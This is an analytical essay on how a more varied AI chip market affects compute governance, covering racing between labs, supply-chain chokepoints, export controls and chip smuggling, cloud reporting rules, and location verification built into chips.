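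*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up and slow down at will. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, the model rules out a permanent race, and in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its best models for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds.

A varied chip market could make it harder to estimate rivals' computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of compute use is much less certain for Google DeepMind, which uses Google's own chips, than for xAI, which uses almost only Nvidia GPUs. This is partly because DeepMind belongs to a larger company, but other companies' sales figures are also less useful for estimating a lab's compute when its parent makes its chips.

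### The danger of too few developers

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce the risk of a race, but many critics see fewer developers as a danger in itself. Corrigan argues that competition would keep the American AI industry from becoming a "digital monoculture" and make the country more resilient to technological surprises. The AI Now Institute says in *A Roadmap for Action* that interest in AI is mostly about "hoarding power for the few", including through control of infrastructure.

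Amodei has made part of this case himself. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described in January, he called AI companies a risk because they control large data centers and the best models and could use their products to manipulate huge numbers of users. He said their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny.

The dispute gained practical importance when the labs began to support a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), critics warn that a slowdown could entrench the leaders just as others are trying to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,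 call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Outside scrutiny is also harder when there are few developers. If several companies have equally good models, researchers can compare them, and an employee who objects to one company's practices can work for another. With a single developer, outsiders would know little beyond what it chose to publish.

Worries about racing and about control over computing power conflict less than they seem to. Racing depends mostly on how many developers compete at the frontier, while much of the concern about control is about who owns the infrastructure and who can use good models. Cheaper chips mostly help developers reach last year's frontier, so they may spread access to AI, including capabilities useful for attacks, without making the race much worse.

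### Where governments can control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs need data centers that outsiders can detect. A seller can refuse someone a physical chip, while a copied algorithm is hard to take back. Chips and operations can be counted. And a few companies dominate key steps in making chips. These properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence who gets to build it.

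Detecting a data center depends little on who designed its chips. Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site, and the same method would work for any data center. Concentration in the chip supply chain varies by stage, and a loss of Nvidia's dominance would affect some stages much more than others.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Effect if Nvidia loses its dominance |
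|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced ones | None, since Nvidia's rivals need the same machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung | Small, unless designers move work to Samsung or Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Small until China makes much more of its own |
| Packaging | TSMC, with Intel and other packaging firms expanding | Slightly weaker control as more firms join |
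| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon; Huawei in China | Weaker control, because officials must deal with several companies |
| Cloud | Five US hyperscalers own about 71% of AI compute | Weaker if more chips go to other owners, stronger if custom chips replace them |

Even at the design stage, control would weaken less than one might expect from the number of vendors. Among the five companies with shipment figures for the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon supplied about 97% of the compute, and all four are American. US officials would have to negotiate with four companies instead of one, but their legal reach would be almost the same.

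Tracking high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the best way to count AI chips. A record of every HBM stack would cover most accelerators, whoever designed them. It would miss chips without HBM, such as those made by Cerebras and about half of the accelerators Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. It would also need the cooperation of South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung are based.

China is the main long-term threat to control at these stages. A shortage of Chinese high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei for now, but with enough memory and better factories, China would have a supply chain that the United States and its allies couldn't shut off.

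### Export controls with several sellers

When one company sells most of the chips, a decision about one product can change a whole country's supply. In April 2025 the US government banned exports of the H20, which, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. With several vendors, each can design a chip just below the legal limit, and officials have to watch all of them. The rules need little change because they already restrict chips mainly by performance rather than maker.

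A wider chip market would make export controls harder to enforce. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is nearly a third of the number of chips Huawei will make in 2026.

More vendors would give smugglers more places to try. If each vendor's sales network had a 90% chance of catching a false buyer, a smuggler who tried one network would succeed 10% of the time, while one who tried four would succeed at least once 34% of the time. This assumes that the networks' mistakes are independent and that each vendor has chips to spare, which is often untrue during a shortage. Shared lists of suspicious buyers would reduce the difference.

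Export controls can also give US labs time to slow down for safety without losing the lead, if Chinese labs are well behind. Amodei describes chip controls as one of several policies that keep options open but are not enough by themselves. But a lead reduces racing only if the labs that hold it use it to be careful. Lawfare quotes US officials who treat competition with China as a reason to go faster, including Vice President Vance, who has warned against pausing for safety.

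Export controls give Washington much less leverage once a buyer it refuses has another supplier. But as long as Nvidia's main rivals are also American, a wider market does little to reduce that leverage over the Gulf states and other buyers.

### Reporting by cloud companies

A rule requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers would work the same way for TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs. It would be most useful against foreign developers who rent chips they can't buy, as Chinese companies do.

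More chips are now outside ordinary clouds. Google installs TPUs in customers' own data centers, and Anthropic plans to lease chips from one company and a building from another. A reporting rule written for cloud companies could miss both arrangements, so it would have to cover anyone who owns or operates a large cluster.

A threshold in operations is also harder to check than a count of chips. In 50 days, 100,000 H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers would complete about 6.5 × 10^25 operations at 15% of their peak speed and 1.5 × 10^26 at 35%. A rule that applied above 10^26 would therefore cover only the second run. With several kinds of chip in use, officials would need good estimates of the speed each one reaches in practice.

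### Checks built into chips

Some checks could be built into the chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends a system based on pings. A server in a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because networks also cause delays, and inspectors would have to follow up on suspicious cases. The chip also needs a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it.

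CSET judges that such a system is affordable, though not cheap, and would produce useful leads. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

With several vendors, the weakest participant limits how well the whole system works. If AMD's chips responded to pings and another company's didn't, smugglers would prefer the other company's. Each designer would need secure keys, compatible software and a way to keep track of chips that change hands. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods at first. Later, one body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and a certified third party would run the servers so that vendors would not be checking their own customers.

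The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some check on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including pings and audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that audits are only "periodic", so smugglers could move chips before inspectors arrive. Congress is considering the bill as part of the annual defense act.

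The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Nvidia can track its chips, its larger rivals probably can too, but smaller designers would find the fixed cost harder to bear, so a costly requirement could protect Nvidia's position.

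### What current proposals assume about chip supply

The Chip Security Act depends on the most important AI chips coming from companies the US government can regulate. That would change only if China exported accelerators in large numbers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, covers only part of the industry. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. AMD and Amazon did not, although Amazon's Trainium is one of the main chips used for Claude. The accord calls for safety controls and audits of signers' models but does not limit how fast they develop AI, so the two companies' absence matters little now, though it would matter a great deal if governments tried to turn the accord into a limit on compute.

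The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to report it. The rule applies whatever chips are used, but it depends on honest reporting by developers whose chip suppliers the EU may be unable to regulate. Huawei's Pangu Ultra has already passed the threshold without American chips. The EU's planned gigafactories would most likely use American accelerators, which are subject to US export rules.

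International proposals rely most on detection. Fudenberg and Koh cite plans in which the United States and China would enforce an agreement to slow down by threatening to sabotage each other's data centers. Neither country would need to control the other's chip supply, but frontier training would have to stay in sites large enough to find. Pretraining still happens in such sites, but much of reinforcement learning can run on inference chips in several smaller ones. Cheap inference chips from many vendors would make that part of AI development harder to detect.
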